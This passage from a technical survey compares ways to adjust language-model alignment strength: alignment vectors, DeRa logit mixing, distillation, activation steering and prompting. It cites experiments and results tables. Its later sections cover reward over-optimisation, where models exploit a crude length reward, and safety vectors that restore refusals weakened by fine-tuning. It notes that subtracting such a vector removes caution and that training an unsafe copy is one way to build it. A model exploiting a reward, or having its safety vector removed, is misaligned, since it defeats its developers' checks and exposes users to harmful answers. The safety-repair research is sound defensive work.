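DeRa is exact for one-token answers if training reached its ideal solution. It is an approximation for longer answers, because it applies the formula for π_λ to each token separately, but the formula is defined for whole answers.

Suppose an answer can open with A or B, and the base model picks each with probability 1/2. A leads equally often to an excellent answer, whose factor e^(r/β) is 3, and a poor one, whose factor is 1. B always leads to a middling answer with a factor of 2. The average factor is 2 for both openings, so the aligned model also picks each with probability 1/2.

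Halving the penalty squares the factors, so B now has 4 and A has an average of (9 + 1)/2 = 5. A retrained model would therefore open with A 56% of the time. DeRa keeps A at 50% for every λ, because the two models give the same probabilities for the first token. It does not account for how a more strongly trained model would choose the excellent ending more reliably, which makes A a better opening. The error grows as λ rises above 1. At λ = 5, the retrained model would pick A 79% of the time.

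### How closely DeRa matches retraining

Liu and colleagues tested the approximation by retraining models at the matching penalties. In the main experiment, they trained a T5-Large model to summarise Reddit posts with β = 0.1, then compared DeRa at strengths from 0.5 to 10 with models retrained at penalties from 0.2 down to 0.01. PaLM 2, a Google model, judged summaries of 1,000 posts. The two sets of win rates followed each other closely, and in both, some strengths above 1 did better than the original training.

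The results were less favourable when the researchers checked how often each model gave the better of two existing summaries the higher average log-probability. DeRa and retraining scored similarly at low λ, but the gap between them grew as λ rose, as the example with A and B would suggest.

DeRa can therefore help find a good training setting with less compute than retraining a model at each candidate setting. With Zephyr-7B, a chat model trained with DPO at β = 0.1, mixing suggested that half the alignment strength, which corresponds to β = 0.2, would score almost as well on MT-Bench. A model retrained at β = 0.2 scored 7.23, compared with 7.37 for the original, and kept more of its ability to solve mathematics problems.

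High strengths cause the same kinds of breakdown as in weight extrapolation. In another experiment, PaLM 2 had to rewrite lists of arguments as prose without adding anything. In the published example, the model invented arguments at λ = 0.011 and wrote an accurate paragraph at λ = 2. At λ = 5, it copied the list word for word and added stray characters.

### When mixing weights and mixing logits agree

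If a model's logits were a linear function of its weights, scaling an alignment vector v would give exactly the same model as DeRa. With J as the matrix of slopes,

h(θ_base + λv) = h_base + λJv = h_base + λ(h_aligned − h_base)

and the right-hand side equals (1 − λ)h_base + λh_aligned.

Deep networks differ from this because each layer multiplies the previous layer's output. In the earlier example of a network that multiplies its two weights, base weights of (1, 1) give a logit of 1, and aligned weights of (2, 2) give a logit of 4.

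| λ | Weights | Logit from mixed weights | Logit from mixed logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | (0, 0) | 0 | −2 |
| 0.5 | (1.5, 1.5) | 2.25 | 2.5 |
| 1 | (2, 2) | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | (3, 3) | 9 | 7 |

If c is a logit's second derivative with respect to λ, and higher-order terms are negligible, the two methods' logits differ by ½cλ(λ − 1). The difference is zero at λ = 0 and λ = 1, where both methods return an original model. Its magnitude is eight times as large at λ = 2 as at λ = 0.5. The choice between combining weights and combining logits therefore matters most for extrapolation and subtraction.

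Liu and colleagues compared mixing weights with mixing logits (DeRa) on Zephyr-7B by sweeping λ from 0 to 2 and scoring the answers on MT-Bench. Mixing weights worked but scored lower. They still suggest it as a way to save compute, because DeRa has to keep both models in memory and run both for every token.

A compensating benefit of DeRa is that a service with many users can give each user a different strength λ within a single batch, because λ is applied only after both models have run. Two full-size models can then replace a set of merged copies. A low-rank adapter offers the same flexibility with far less computation.

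### Making logit mixing cheaper

Distillation removes DeRa's extra computation by training one model to reproduce the mixed probabilities. In *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) used it to shorten the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. Their aligned model was DeepScaleR, which other developers had made from the same model with 3,800 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning. The researchers mixed the two models' logits at a chosen λ and trained the original model for 200 steps to match the result. The table shows accuracy on a competition exam and on a broader set of mathematics problems, and the average reduction in tokens.

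| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 30.0% | 80.2% | – |
| DeepScaleR | 37.5% | 85.2% | 34% |
| Distilled, λ = 0.5 | 38.3% | 83.7% | 17% |
| Distilled, λ = 1.5 | 41.3% | 85.2% | 37% |
| Distilled, λ = 2 | 37.5% | 85.0% | 42% |
| Distilled, λ = 10 | 29.6% | 81.6% | 51% |
| Distilled twice, λ = 2 | 29.2% | 81.4% | 55% |

At λ = 2, the distilled model was about as accurate as DeepScaleR and gave shorter answers. The differences on AIME amount to only a few problems, since the exam has 30. Zhu and colleagues emphasise the 55% saving and say that it involves no loss of performance. That is fair compared with the original model, but the model with that saving loses most of DeepScaleR's gain in accuracy. Distillation also fixes λ, so changing the strength requires another short training run.

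*Adding Alignment Control to Language Models* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2025) keeps λ adjustable in a single model by inserting a copy of the first layer before the original layers. The method sets some of the new layer's weights to zero so that it initially passes its input through unchanged, then trains only this layer with DPO. During generation, it runs the model both with and without the new layer and mixes the two sets of logits.

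This mostly saves memory for weights, because it avoids storing a second full model. Both versions of the text still have to pass through all the remaining layers, and when Zhu and colleagues built the method into vLLM, it needed a larger KV cache and produced fewer tokens per second.

The results with Qwen2.5-7B show a useful range of control and its side effects. Arena-Hard is an automated test of the quality of a model's answers, and the last column is the MT-Bench score for the second reply in a conversation.

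| λ | Arena-Hard win rate | GSM8K accuracy | Second reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.3% | 82.2% | 7.01 |
| 0.5 | 30.5% | 77.8% | 7.53 |
| 1 | 45.1% | 72.7% | 6.70 |
| 1.5 | 50.8% | 69.0% | 5.94 |
| 2 | 50.3% | 65.5% | 5.58 |

Mathematics performance falls with each increase in λ, although the win rate keeps rising until λ = 1.5. The decline in second replies seems to come from the added layer rather than from extrapolation. In the later paper, DeRa at λ = 2 used a fully trained DPO model and scored 8.28 on second replies, with an Arena-Hard win rate of 58%. Training a single layer takes less compute, but here the preference did not carry over well to longer conversations.

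Setting λ below zero can also reverse the added layer's effect. Zhu and colleagues trained a layer to make a 7-billion-weight reasoning model answer more briefly. With a negative λ, the model reasoned for longer and its accuracy rose by nearly 4% on average across three mathematics tests.

### Direct comparisons with weight mixing

Shahriar and colleagues did not compare their alignment vectors with any reward-guided method. The closest evidence comes from research on combining preferences, where rewarded soups are a standard baseline.

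Xu and colleagues compared GenARM with soups of DPO models on Alpaca-7B (an instruction-tuned LLaMA), using separate preference data for helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4 judged answers to 500 prompts, and GenARM reached better combinations of the two qualities. But the soup's coefficients had to add up to 1, while GenARM's coefficient for harmlessness could rise to 5. Some of GenARM's advantage may come from this wider range, which alignment vectors could also use.

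Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) ran a cleaner test in *PARM*. They trained one DPO model for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, again from Alpaca-7B, and mixed them at eleven ratios from 0:1 to 1:0. The soup averages the models' weights, while MOD averages their logits. Two reward models scored the answers.

Two measures summarise the results. Hypervolume is the area that the Pareto front encloses, measured from a fixed point of poor performance, so a larger number means better trade-offs. The preference match is the sum of the scores, weighted by how much weight the user gave each quality and averaged over all ratios. It is higher when the model does well on what the user asked for.

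| Method | Hypervolume | Preference match |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded soup (mixed weights) | 69.8 | 1.40 |
| MOD (mixed logits) | 90.0 | 2.15 |
| GenARM (two reward models) | 99.3 | 0.80 |
| PARM (one joint reward model) | 113.4 | 2.59 |

The first two rows are the most informative comparison available because both methods mix models from the same DPO setup. Mixing logits gave 29% more hypervolume and a better preference match than mixing weights. At the ratios 0:1 and 1:0, the two methods use the same single model, so the advantage must come from the mixtures in between. This agrees with the Zephyr result, and together they suggest that weight mixing loses some quality in exchange for needing fewer computing resources to run.

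GenARM has a larger hypervolume than either, but the worst preference match. Lin and colleagues found that its models clustered in parts of the Pareto front and left gaps elsewhere, so a user who asked for a particular balance of helpfulness and harmlessness would often get a different one. Lin and colleagues attribute this to training the two reward models separately. Separately trained alignment vectors have the same weakness.

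PARM avoids it by training one reward model for all ratios at once. For each training batch, the researchers draw random weights α for the preferences and minimise the loss with those weights. A low-rank update makes the reward model's own weights depend on α:

θ(α) = θ₀ + shared update + α₁u₁ + α₂u₂

*UniARM* (2026), a later paper on the same problem, describes the difference similarly, saying that GenARM combines whole reward models while PARM combines parts of one model's parameters. The formula for combining those parts has the same form as a sum of alignment vectors. This suggests that weight mixing can work well when the vectors are trained to work together, at least inside a reward model. Nobody has reported testing this with alignment vectors for the main model.

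Each further preference also slows decoding, unless the preferences share one guide model. Lin and colleagues guided Llama-2-7B-Chat towards three preferences with models of 1.1 billion weights. Generating 512 tokens took 59 seconds with three DPO models, 48 with GenARM and 39 with PARM. Merged alignment vectors avoid this slowdown.

These comparisons with soups do not include contrastive vectors, extrapolation or a separate search for each strength, and they use small models, judged by reward models or GPT-4. They are good evidence that logit mixing beats plain averaging, but weaker evidence of how well alignment vectors can perform at their best.

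### Over-optimising the reward

Every method that strengthens a preference also amplifies errors in measuring it. If a reward model scores a bad answer 2 points too high, the ideal model makes that answer 7.4 times too likely relative to others at β = 1, and 55 times too likely at β = 0.5. Best-of-n has the same problem because a larger set of samples is more likely to include an answer that the reward model overrates.

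Liu and colleagues show this with a deliberately crude reward for summaries of 40 to 50 tokens, regardless of content. As λ rose, more summaries had the right length, but their quality fell. A model can get this reward by copying the start of the text and stopping at the right length.

Ashrafi and colleagues found a subtler case when they used a reward model to steer the hidden states of Vicuna-7B, another LLaMA-based chat model. They measured the results with both the same reward model and independent judges.

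| Method | Average reward | Win rate, judged by GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | −5.59 | 81.2% |
| Guided editing | −5.41 | 73.3% |
| The same, trained to separate good and bad answers further | −5.36 | 72.4% |
| The same, with a limit on that separation | −5.29 | 74.6% |

DPO had the lowest reward and the highest win rate. Between the second and third rows, the reward rose while the win rate fell, and it also fell under the other two judges. Engineers who choose a strength, or λ for an alignment vector, should therefore use a judge or reward model that played no part in training or guidance.

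### Choosing between the methods

The choice of method often depends on how much access one has to the model. A customer who only receives text from a closed model can use best-of-n, while GenARM, PITA and DeRa need next-token probabilities, and an alignment vector needs the weights. For a team that has the weights and wants one fixed strength, a merged vector takes the least compute to run. DeRa is better for estimating the effect of retraining with a different penalty, and GenARM suits a model too large for the team to train.

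| Method | Access needed | Training | Work per token | Strength setting | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment vector | Weights of both models | One preference run | Same as the base once merged | λ, fixed in each merged copy | Spillover, and breakdown at high λ |
| Best-of-n | Text only | Reward model | n times the base, plus scoring | n | Returns overrated answers; misses rare good ones |
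| GenARM | Next-token probabilities and a shared vocabulary | Token-level reward model | Base plus reward model | 1/β | Poor match to the requested mix of preferences |
| PITA | Next-token probabilities | Guide, with repeated rounds of comparisons | Base plus guide | 1/η | Moves far from the base model |
| DeRa | Logits of both models | One preference run | Two full models | λ, separate for each user | Copied or incoherent text at high λ |
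| Distilled DeRa | Base weights and both models' logits | Preference run plus short distillation | Same as the base | λ, fixed in training | Loses accuracy at high λ |
| Added layer | Weights | One extra layer | Nearly two full passes | λ, separate for each user | Worse mathematics and later replies |

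## Compared with prompting and activation steering

The simplest way to change how a model answers is to add an instruction to the prompt. Another option is activation steering, which edits the model's activations. Neither changes the weights, and both usually take less preparation than an alignment vector, so training one is worthwhile only if it gives better control.

### Instructions versus edited weights

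As a baseline, Shahriar and colleagues prompted the unedited Mistral-7B to give expert, generic or avoidance answers, and compared the results with those from the edited weights. The table shows how often each method produced the requested level, measured first by likelihood (preference accuracy) and then by GPT-4's sorting of generated answers.

| Domain | Requested level | Prompt, likelihood | Vector, likelihood | Prompt, GPT-4 | Vector, GPT-4 |
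|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | Expert | 0.78 | 0.95 | 90% | 100% |
| Medical | Generic | 0.31 | 0.44 | 50% | 60% |
| Medical | Avoidance | 0.15 | 0.84 | 30% | 75% |
| Financial | Expert | 0.84 | 0.85 | 95% | 100% |
| Financial | Generic | 0.43 | 0.42 | 25% | 50% |
| Financial | Avoidance | 0.16 | 0.73 | 20% | 85% |
| Legal | Expert | 0.79 | 1.00 | 100% | 100% |
| Legal | Generic | 0.41 | 0.39 | 35% | 65% |
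| Legal | Avoidance | 0.29 | 0.80 | 45% | 95% |

Prompting failed most clearly when the goal was to avoid giving medical advice. Told to avoid medical questions, the model still gave generic advice in 55% of its answers and expert advice in 15%. Prompting and alignment vectors performed similarly when the goal was expert answers, because the model already answered like an expert by default.

The results for generic answers are harder to interpret. Measured by likelihood, prompting matches the vector on financial and legal questions, but the vector does better when GPT-4 sorts the answers. Surprisingly, the instruction to avoid a topic produced more generic answers than the instruction to be generic in all three domains. On financial questions, it produced 60% generic answers, compared with 50% for the vector. The wording of the prompt evidently matters, but the experiment tested only one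 instruction per level against many values of λ, so it compares a tuned vector with an untuned prompt. It also covers only one small model.

With about 20 answers per setting, the avoidance gaps are 9 to 13 answers. These gaps are too large to attribute to chance, but a better prompt might have narrowed them.

### What a longer prompt costs

Shahriar and colleagues also write that prompting nearly doubles the computation needed for inference, so their method halves it compared with prompting. This can be true only if the instructions are about as long as the question and answer together. For a 100-token question and a 300-token answer, the instructions would have to be about 400 tokens long.

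| Setup | Tokens to process per request | Compared with edited weights |
|---|---|---|
| Edited weights, no instruction | 400 | 1 |
| 40-token instruction | 440 | 1.1 |
| 400-token instruction | 800 | 2 |
| 400-token instruction, cached over 1,000 requests | 400.4 | 1.001 |

The last row uses prefix caching, in which the server computes the instruction's keys and values for the first request and reuses them for the other 999. This works because a token's keys and values depend only on that token and the ones before it. The opening text has to be identical in every request, so putting each user's name before the instruction would prevent the reuse.

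Even without caching, doubling the tokens doesn't double the time, because a GPU processes a prompt's tokens in parallel and generates only the answer one token at a time.

A cached instruction still adds some work, because every new token attends to it. In Mistral-7B, the keys and values for one token take up about 0.13 MB, so a 400-token instruction takes up 52 MB. For a single user, reading these 52 MB adds 0.4% to the 14 GB of weights that the GPU reads for each answer token. If the server reads them separately for each of 50 users in a batch, they add 2.6 GB, or 19%. Software that reads the shared instruction once for the whole batch avoids most of this extra reading.

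Making the vector requires a 72-hour training run on an A100. If that GPU can process 10,000 prompt tokens a second, it could process a 400-token instruction about 6.5 million times in the same 72 hours, even without caching. Saving compute is therefore a weak reason to replace a prompt with a vector, except for a service with very heavy traffic and long instructions that differ from user to user.

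### Asking stronger models for "slightly" or "much"

Larger models follow instructions better than Mistral-7B, but adjusting a preference also requires them to follow a request to the right degree. Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, tested this by having models rewrite texts to be, for example, slightly more formal or much longer. They scored reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length on scales from 0 to 1, and made 2,048 requests that each changed three of the four. Two ratios describe the errors:

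miscalibration = error along the requested direction ÷ size of the requested change

side effects = movement in other directions ÷ size of the actual change

If a user asks for formality to rise by 0.5, and the rewrite raises formality by 0.3 and length by 0.4, the text has moved a straight-line distance of 0.5. Miscalibration is the 0.2 shortfall in formality divided by the 0.5 requested, which is 0.4. The side effects are the 0.4 change in length divided by the 0.5 moved, which is 0.8.

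Miscalibration fell from 0.667 for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights to 0.455 for the 70-billion version. Side effects barely improved with size. The best model, Llama 3.3 70B, had a median side-effect score of 0.718, which means that a typical rewrite moved about as far in unrequested directions as in the requested one. GPT and Qwen3 models showed similar trends. More elaborate prompts, including ones that told the model to change nothing else, did not help. Picking the best of many attempts helped but took much more computation.

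Chang and colleagues acknowledge that some of the miscalibration may be disagreement about what "slightly" means. *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?* (Tabach, 2026) tested how Claude Haiku, a small Anthropic model, converts such words into numbers. Each instruction contained one of ten intensity words, from "slightly" to "drastically", and the model had to respond with a numerical allocation of resources. Over 6,620 runs, the ten words produced only five different median amounts, and the four mildest all produced the same one. The differences between words disappeared as the system neared its capacity.

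A prompt can usually move a model in the right direction, but words convey only roughly how far it should go. A number, such as a word limit, is clearer when the quantity can be counted. The newest models in the rewriting test date from spring 2025, and later ones may do better. Neither study tested an alignment vector on the same requests, and the spillover between medical, financial and legal advice suggests that a vector would have side effects too.

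### Training a model to read a setting

Developers can make prompts more precise by teaching the model what a number in the prompt means. SteerLM (Dong and colleagues, 2023) scores training answers for attributes such as humour, writes the scores into the prompt as control tokens, and trains the model to produce each answer from its question and scores. A user can then change a score to get a different kind of answer. Rewards-in-Context (Yang and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to several preferences at once by putting scores from reward models in the prompt.

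This approach can train the middle of the scale directly. If generic medical answers were scored 1 and expert ones 2, the model would see many examples of answers that should score 1. The alignment vector in MEAV produced generic answers only as an intermediate stage between expertise and refusal. A score also adds just a few tokens, and users with different settings can share one copy of the weights. The disadvantage, as Shahriar and colleagues point out, is that the model has to learn a particular data format. Adding an attribute takes another training run, and a score outside the trained range has no defined meaning.

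*MetaAlign* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) trains a model to follow preferences written in ordinary language. The prompt has one part for the company that provides the model and another for the user. Each part can put safety first, put helpfulness first or state no priority, and a table sets the correct behaviour on harmful requests for each of the nine combinations. The training data pair each harmful request with both a harmful and a harmless answer, and the prompt determines which is correct. The researchers also attach random priorities to harmless questions while keeping the helpful answer, because the model could otherwise learn to refuse whenever the prompt mentions safety.

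Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion weights on 38,900 examples, most of which concerned either these priorities or users' opinions on debate questions. They conclude that the models can follow any preference given in the prompt, which is a broad claim given that they tested only those two subjects. The safety setting has three positions rather than a continuous scale. They also note that keeping the two parts separate works well with prefix caching.

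Classifier-free guidance makes the strength of an ordinary instruction continuously adjustable. It runs the same model with and without the instruction and mixes the logits as DeRa does, with the prompted model in place of the aligned one. This needs no preference training, but it takes two passes per token. *DIAL* (2026) removes the second pass by training a small adapter to reproduce the mixed probabilities at strengths from 0.5 to 2. Above 2, the mixed text became less coherent. The adapter takes the instruction and strength as input and adjusts the model's activations. For Gemma-2-9B it has 20.6 million weights, and the model keeps 96–99% of its normal output speed in vLLM. *DIAL* reports that the requested style grew steadily stronger as the strength setting increased. One adapter also handles instructions absent from its training, whereas every new alignment vector needs its own training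 run.

### What steering can and cannot express

*DIAL*'s adapter is an elaborate form of activation steering. The basic method uses a fixed vector s, which the software adds to the activations h at a chosen layer:

h′ = h + λs

The usual way to get s is contrastive activation addition (CAA). Engineers run the model on examples that show a behaviour and examples that don't, average the activations in each group, and subtract one average from the other. The method needs no training and often works with little data. In Mistral-7B, s has 4,096 numbers, so a server can easily store a different vector and strength for every user.

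A weight edit changes the layer's calculation instead:

(W + λΔW)h = Wh + λΔWh

The added term, λΔWh, depends on the input h, while a steering vector adds the same λs to every activation. Suppose medical questions give activations of (1, 0), legal questions give (0, 1), and the weight edit is a matrix that multiplies the first number by 0.4 and sets the second to zero. At λ = 1, the edit shifts medical activations by (0.4, 0) and doesn't change legal ones. A steering vector of (0.4, 0) would shift both. A weight edit can therefore be more selective, although the vectors in MEAV show that preference training doesn't always produce a selective edit.

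*DIAL*'s adapter avoids this limit by calculating a new direction at each token, along with a threshold that depends on λ. It pushes the activations only as far as the threshold, and leaves them unchanged if they are already past it.

### Reliability and side effects

Steering vectors work well on average for many behaviours, but their effect on a single prompt is hard to predict. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) describes earlier findings that a vector can have no effect on some prompts, or the opposite of the intended effect. The paper itself studies CAA in Llama-2-7B-Chat on 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality.

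Braun's own experiments show how to spot an unreliable vector in advance. A steering vector is the average of the activation differences between paired examples. The more closely those differences point in the same direction, the more reliably the vector works. If they point in different directions, the behaviour probably doesn't correspond to a single direction in the model. Braun also tried seven ways of prompting the model for the examples. The resulting vectors had different directions but performed similarly, so rewording the examples is unlikely to help when a behaviour steers badly.

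*DIAL* points out that raising the steering strength λ may not produce more of a behaviour and may only make the text less fluent, because engineers fit steering vectors to examples that either show the behaviour or don't, with nothing in between. The training data for alignment vectors also lacks intermediate examples. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) compared steering targets of different precision and found that models usually took on a broad concept without losing quality. When the target also specified how to express the concept, they tended either to miss the style or to follow the user's instructions less well. Most steering methods failed at the most specific targets.

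A vector built from contrasting examples can also capture a difference other than the intended one. *Policy Gradient Steering* (Poupart, Beynier and Maudet, 2026) shows this with a small network that moves through a grid by one of two routes. Without steering, the network took the upper route 43% of the time. A CAA vector meant to favour that route changed the figure to 41%, while fine-tuning raised it to 86%. At the fork, the network receives the same input and computes the same activations whichever route it then takes, so the difference there is zero. The CAA vector contained only differences between the places the network reached afterwards. A vector built from gradients, which measure how the activations at the fork affect the choice, raised the figure to 82%.

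A language model's activations at each token depend on the text up to that point, so a refusal and a full answer to the same question have identical activations until their first different token. A steering vector averaged over whole answers may therefore capture the features of refusal text more than what makes the model start refusing. DPO avoids this problem because it trains on the probability of every token, including the first.

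Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Activations*, compare prompting, fine-tuning and steering on eight criteria, including reliability, data needs and how easy the change is to undo. They say prompting takes few resources but is sensitive to wording. They describe full fine-tuning as reliable at changing the target behaviour, but resource-intensive and likely to alter other behaviour. They also treat fine-tuning as hard to reverse, but engineers can undo an alignment vector at any time if they keep the base weights.

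### Deriving steering vectors from weight updates

Two studies from 2026 connect the methods mathematically. Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, start with a weight update and ask how the activations change as its strength rises from zero:

h(λ) ≈ h(0) + λ · (dh/dλ at λ = 0)

The derivative has the same role as a steering vector, but it differs from prompt to prompt. Averaging it over many prompts gives a fixed vector. This vector is inexact because it ignores both the variation between prompts and the curvature that any straight-line estimate leaves out.

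The researchers used example answers instead of preference pairs to train adapters that made three small models answer with laboured analogies, in bullet points or in archaic language. They tested every combination of the three styles and used classifiers to measure how often the requested styles appeared.

| Method | Analogies | Bullet points | Archaic language | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAA, one layer | 2.1% | 42.9% | 37.3% | 27.4% |
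| Linear-AcT, one layer | 1.1% | 45.8% | 44.1% | 30.3% |
| First-order vector, one layer | 20.2% | 63.5% | 44.2% | 42.6% |
| Weight updates, all layers | 74.2% | 94.3% | 66.1% | 78.2% |

Linear-AcT, which fits a linear map to the activations, was the best of five existing steering methods. The first-order vectors clearly beat it on average, but most of the advantage came from Qwen2.5-VL-3B, where they averaged 55.4%, compared with 25.4% for the best existing method. On Mistral-7B and Gemma-4-E2B, the lead was 1.5 points or less.

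The weight updates did far better than any kind of steering, though the comparison isn't equal because the updates acted on every layer and the steering vectors acted on only one. The size of the gap for analogies still makes sense, since an analogy has to suit the question, while bullet points look much the same in any answer and can be produced by adding the same vector every time.

Kunda and colleagues also addressed interference between weight updates that are added together. For each pair of styles, they trained a correction scaled by the product of the two strengths, λ₁λ₂, and they trained another correction for all three styles together. They trained these corrections to match a mix of the separately trained models' logits. The corrections raised the average for combined weight updates from 78.2% to 79.9%, and for first-order steering from 42.6% to 46.4%.

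Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, look at where in the network steering can imitate a weight edit. A feed-forward block first computes an intermediate result m from its input, then multiplies it by an output matrix W_d. For a small weight change, the output changes by

W_d Δm + ΔW_d m

Steering the block's input can change m and so imitate the first term, but not the second, which comes from changing the output matrix. Steering after the block can imitate both terms.

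They therefore applied steering at the end of each block and trained two versions. One adds a fixed vector, and the other uses a low-rank matrix to calculate the shift from the current activations. The table shows average accuracy on six reasoning and question-answering tasks, in points above or below full fine-tuning.

| Model | LoRA adapter on the weights | Input-dependent steering | Fixed steering vectors |
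|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | −2.2 | −0.2 | −2.6 |
| Gemma-3-1B | −1.7 | −0.7 | −4.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | +0.8 | −0.9 | −3.4 |

Making the shift depend on the input recovered 2.4 to 4.0 points. This fits the algebra above and suggests that much of ordinary steering's weakness comes from keeping the shift constant rather than from changing activations. Input-dependent steering trained about a tenth as many parameters as LoRA.

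Steering after a block differs from editing the block's weights because a block adds its result to its own input. Steering changes the sum, while a weight edit changes only the result. Adila and colleagues expected steering and weight edits to complement each other, and they report gains of up to 3.8% from training both. But in their main comparison, the combination beat every method used alone in only three of nine tests, by at most 0.6 points.

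The experiment closest to a test of preferences is instruction tuning of Llama 3.1 8B. On AlpacaEval 2.0, full fine-tuning had a length-controlled win rate of 11.5%, input-dependent steering 11.3% and LoRA 10.5%. These are nearly equal, given standard errors of about half a point. Trained steering of this kind needs as much data as fine-tuning, and so do first-order vectors, because they require training the weight update first. The remaining advantages of steering are a small file and a strength that can vary with every request, but a low-rank weight adapter also offers both.

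### Choosing between them

Prompting is the sensible first step, and it may be the only option for customers of a closed model. Engineers should tune the prompt as carefully as they tune λ, by trying perhaps ten wordings on a tuning set and testing the best one on new questions. If a strong model then does what they want, an alignment vector will add little.

Contrastive activation addition (CAA) is worth trying when a team can access the model's activations but has only a few dozen examples, or wants to find out quickly whether a behaviour can be adjusted at all. Checking how well the activation differences agree takes minutes and can spare the team a long search for a steering strength when none works. Control tokens suit a product with a few named levels better, such as brief, standard and detailed, if the developers are training the model anyway and have examples of each level.

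An alignment vector makes most sense when a small open model ignores instructions, as Mistral-7B did when told to avoid medical questions, and the team has thousands of preference pairs and expects to keep the vector at one strength for a long time. The methods also work together. In *DIAL*, combining steering with a prompt improved compliance with checkable instructions, such as answering in JSON, so a team should test its vector with the instruction still in place.

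## Safety as an adjustable setting

Refusing dangerous requests is one of the preferences that developers train into a model, so engineers can put it in a safety vector and scale it. Fine-tuning a model for a company's own task can make it answer requests it used to refuse, and engineers mostly use safety vectors to try to restore those refusals. Subtracting a safety vector can also make a model less cautious, so people disagree about who should control the vector's strength.

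### Why fine-tuning weakens refusals

Fine-tuning rewards a model for good answers to the new task. If the training data contain no harmful requests, nothing in the loss stops the weights behind refusals from changing. In *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models with 3 to 8 billion weights on harmless data from up to five fields. Averaged over seven safety benchmarks, the refusal rate fell in 15 of the 16 fine-tuned models. Mathematics data lowered it by at most 5.6 percentage points, and general instructions lowered it by 26 to 44. Programming data lowered it by 64.5 points in Llama-3.2-3B but only 0.3 in Qwen3-4B, so a team can't predict the drop from the field alone.

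A common explanation is that refusals depend on a few directions in the weights, which training on a broad task overwrites, but the original mechanism may partly survive. In *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026) calculated a "refusal direction", a steering vector made from harmful and harmless prompts, for Llama-2-7B-Chat and for a medical version of it. Building the original model's direction into the medical model's weights cut the success rate of GCG, an automated attack on safeguards, from 31% to 4%, while the medical model's own direction cut it only to 25%. The medical model apparently still responds to the original signal for refusing but produces that signal less reliably.

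If v is a safety vector, fine-tuning has this effect in the simplest case:

θ_tuned = θ_aligned + task change − c · v

The number c is how much of the safety vector v the model lost. Adding λv leaves a net change of (λ − c)v, so the repair is exact only when λ = c, and c isn't known in advance. With λ = 0.5, a model that lost 0.8 of the vector is still 0.3 short, while one that lost 0.4 ends up more cautious than it was originally.

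### RESTA, an early repair

Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, introduced a method called RESTA, which has four steps:

1. Fine-tune an aligned model, here Llama-2-7B-Chat, for a task.
2. Train a separate copy of the aligned model on harmful questions with compliant answers.
3. Subtract the unsafe copy's weights from the aligned model's to get v.
4. Add 0.5v to the model from step 1.

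The unsafe copy remains helpful, so subtracting its weights should mostly isolate safety. Ilharco and colleagues used the same approach in their toxicity experiment, training the unwanted behaviour and then reversing it. Subtracting the model's weights as they were before preference training would be more direct, but the difference would also include helpfulness, because Llama 2's preference training taught helpfulness and safety together.

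Bhardwaj and colleagues tested the repair on CATQA, a set of 550 harmful questions they wrote, and used GPT-4 to judge the answers. The original Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 2.2% of the questions. The table shows models fine-tuned with LoRA adapters. Each task has its own test, so task scores are comparable only within a row.

| Fine-tuned for | Harmful answers, before repair | Harmful answers, after | Task score, before | Task score, after |
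|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 36.0% | 15.0% | 65.0 | 64.2 |
| Hindi | 21.2% | 6.2% | 41.5 | 40.6 |
| English | 33.2% | 13.5% | 90.0 | 89.0 |
| Programming | 46.4% | 20.9% | 15.9 | 14.6 |
| Mathematics | 31.1% | 10.5% | 26.4 | 26.4 |

RESTA removed more than half of the harmful answers in every row, but the programming model still gave harmful answers to a fifth of the questions. It worked better after full fine-tuning, where the average rate of harmful answers fell from 22.2% to 4.7%. Bhardwaj and colleagues report small relative losses in task performance, 2.41% for LoRA and 0.47% for full fine-tuning.

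The CATQA results somewhat overstate how well the method works, because the researchers used 100 of the benchmark's questions to train the unsafe copy. However, the average rate of harmful answers from LoRA models also fell on HarmfulQA, a separate benchmark, from 18.2% to 5.9%. The method worked less well in other languages, lowering harmful answers from 54% to 27% on a Vietnamese translation of CATQA and from 55% to 38% on a Chinese one.

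Bhardwaj and colleagues used λ = 0.5 for every task and lacked the resources for an extensive search. When they varied λ for the Chinese model, safety rose to about Llama 2's original level by λ = 1, while the task score stayed close to its starting value. Some of the remaining harm in the table may therefore be due to λ being too low.

### LSSF: keeping only part of the vector

Training an unsafe copy changes more than its willingness to refuse, and the safety vector contains those other changes. Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *LSSF*, try to remove them with a low-rank filter. Their filter chooses what to keep based on the aligned model's activations when it refuses, rather than keeping the vector's largest patterns as some filters do.

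1. Run the aligned model on 128 harmful questions with refusals as answers, and record the outputs of each weight matrix.
2. Use singular value decomposition to find the directions in which those outputs vary most. Let pᵢ be direction i's share of the total squared size.
3. Calculate −pᵢ log pᵢ for each direction. Starting with the strongest, keep directions until their sum exceeds a chosen share, η, of the total for all directions.
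4. Project the safety vector onto the directions kept, and add the result to the fine-tuned model.

The repaired model is θ_tuned + λPv, where P is the projection. Suppose three directions in a matrix hold shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 of its squared size. Step 3 gives them values of 0.25, 0.32 and 0.23, so the first accounts for 31% of the total and the first two for 71%. With η = 0.5, the filter keeps two directions, although the first alone holds 70% of the squared size. The filter keeps more directions in layers whose outputs are spread out.

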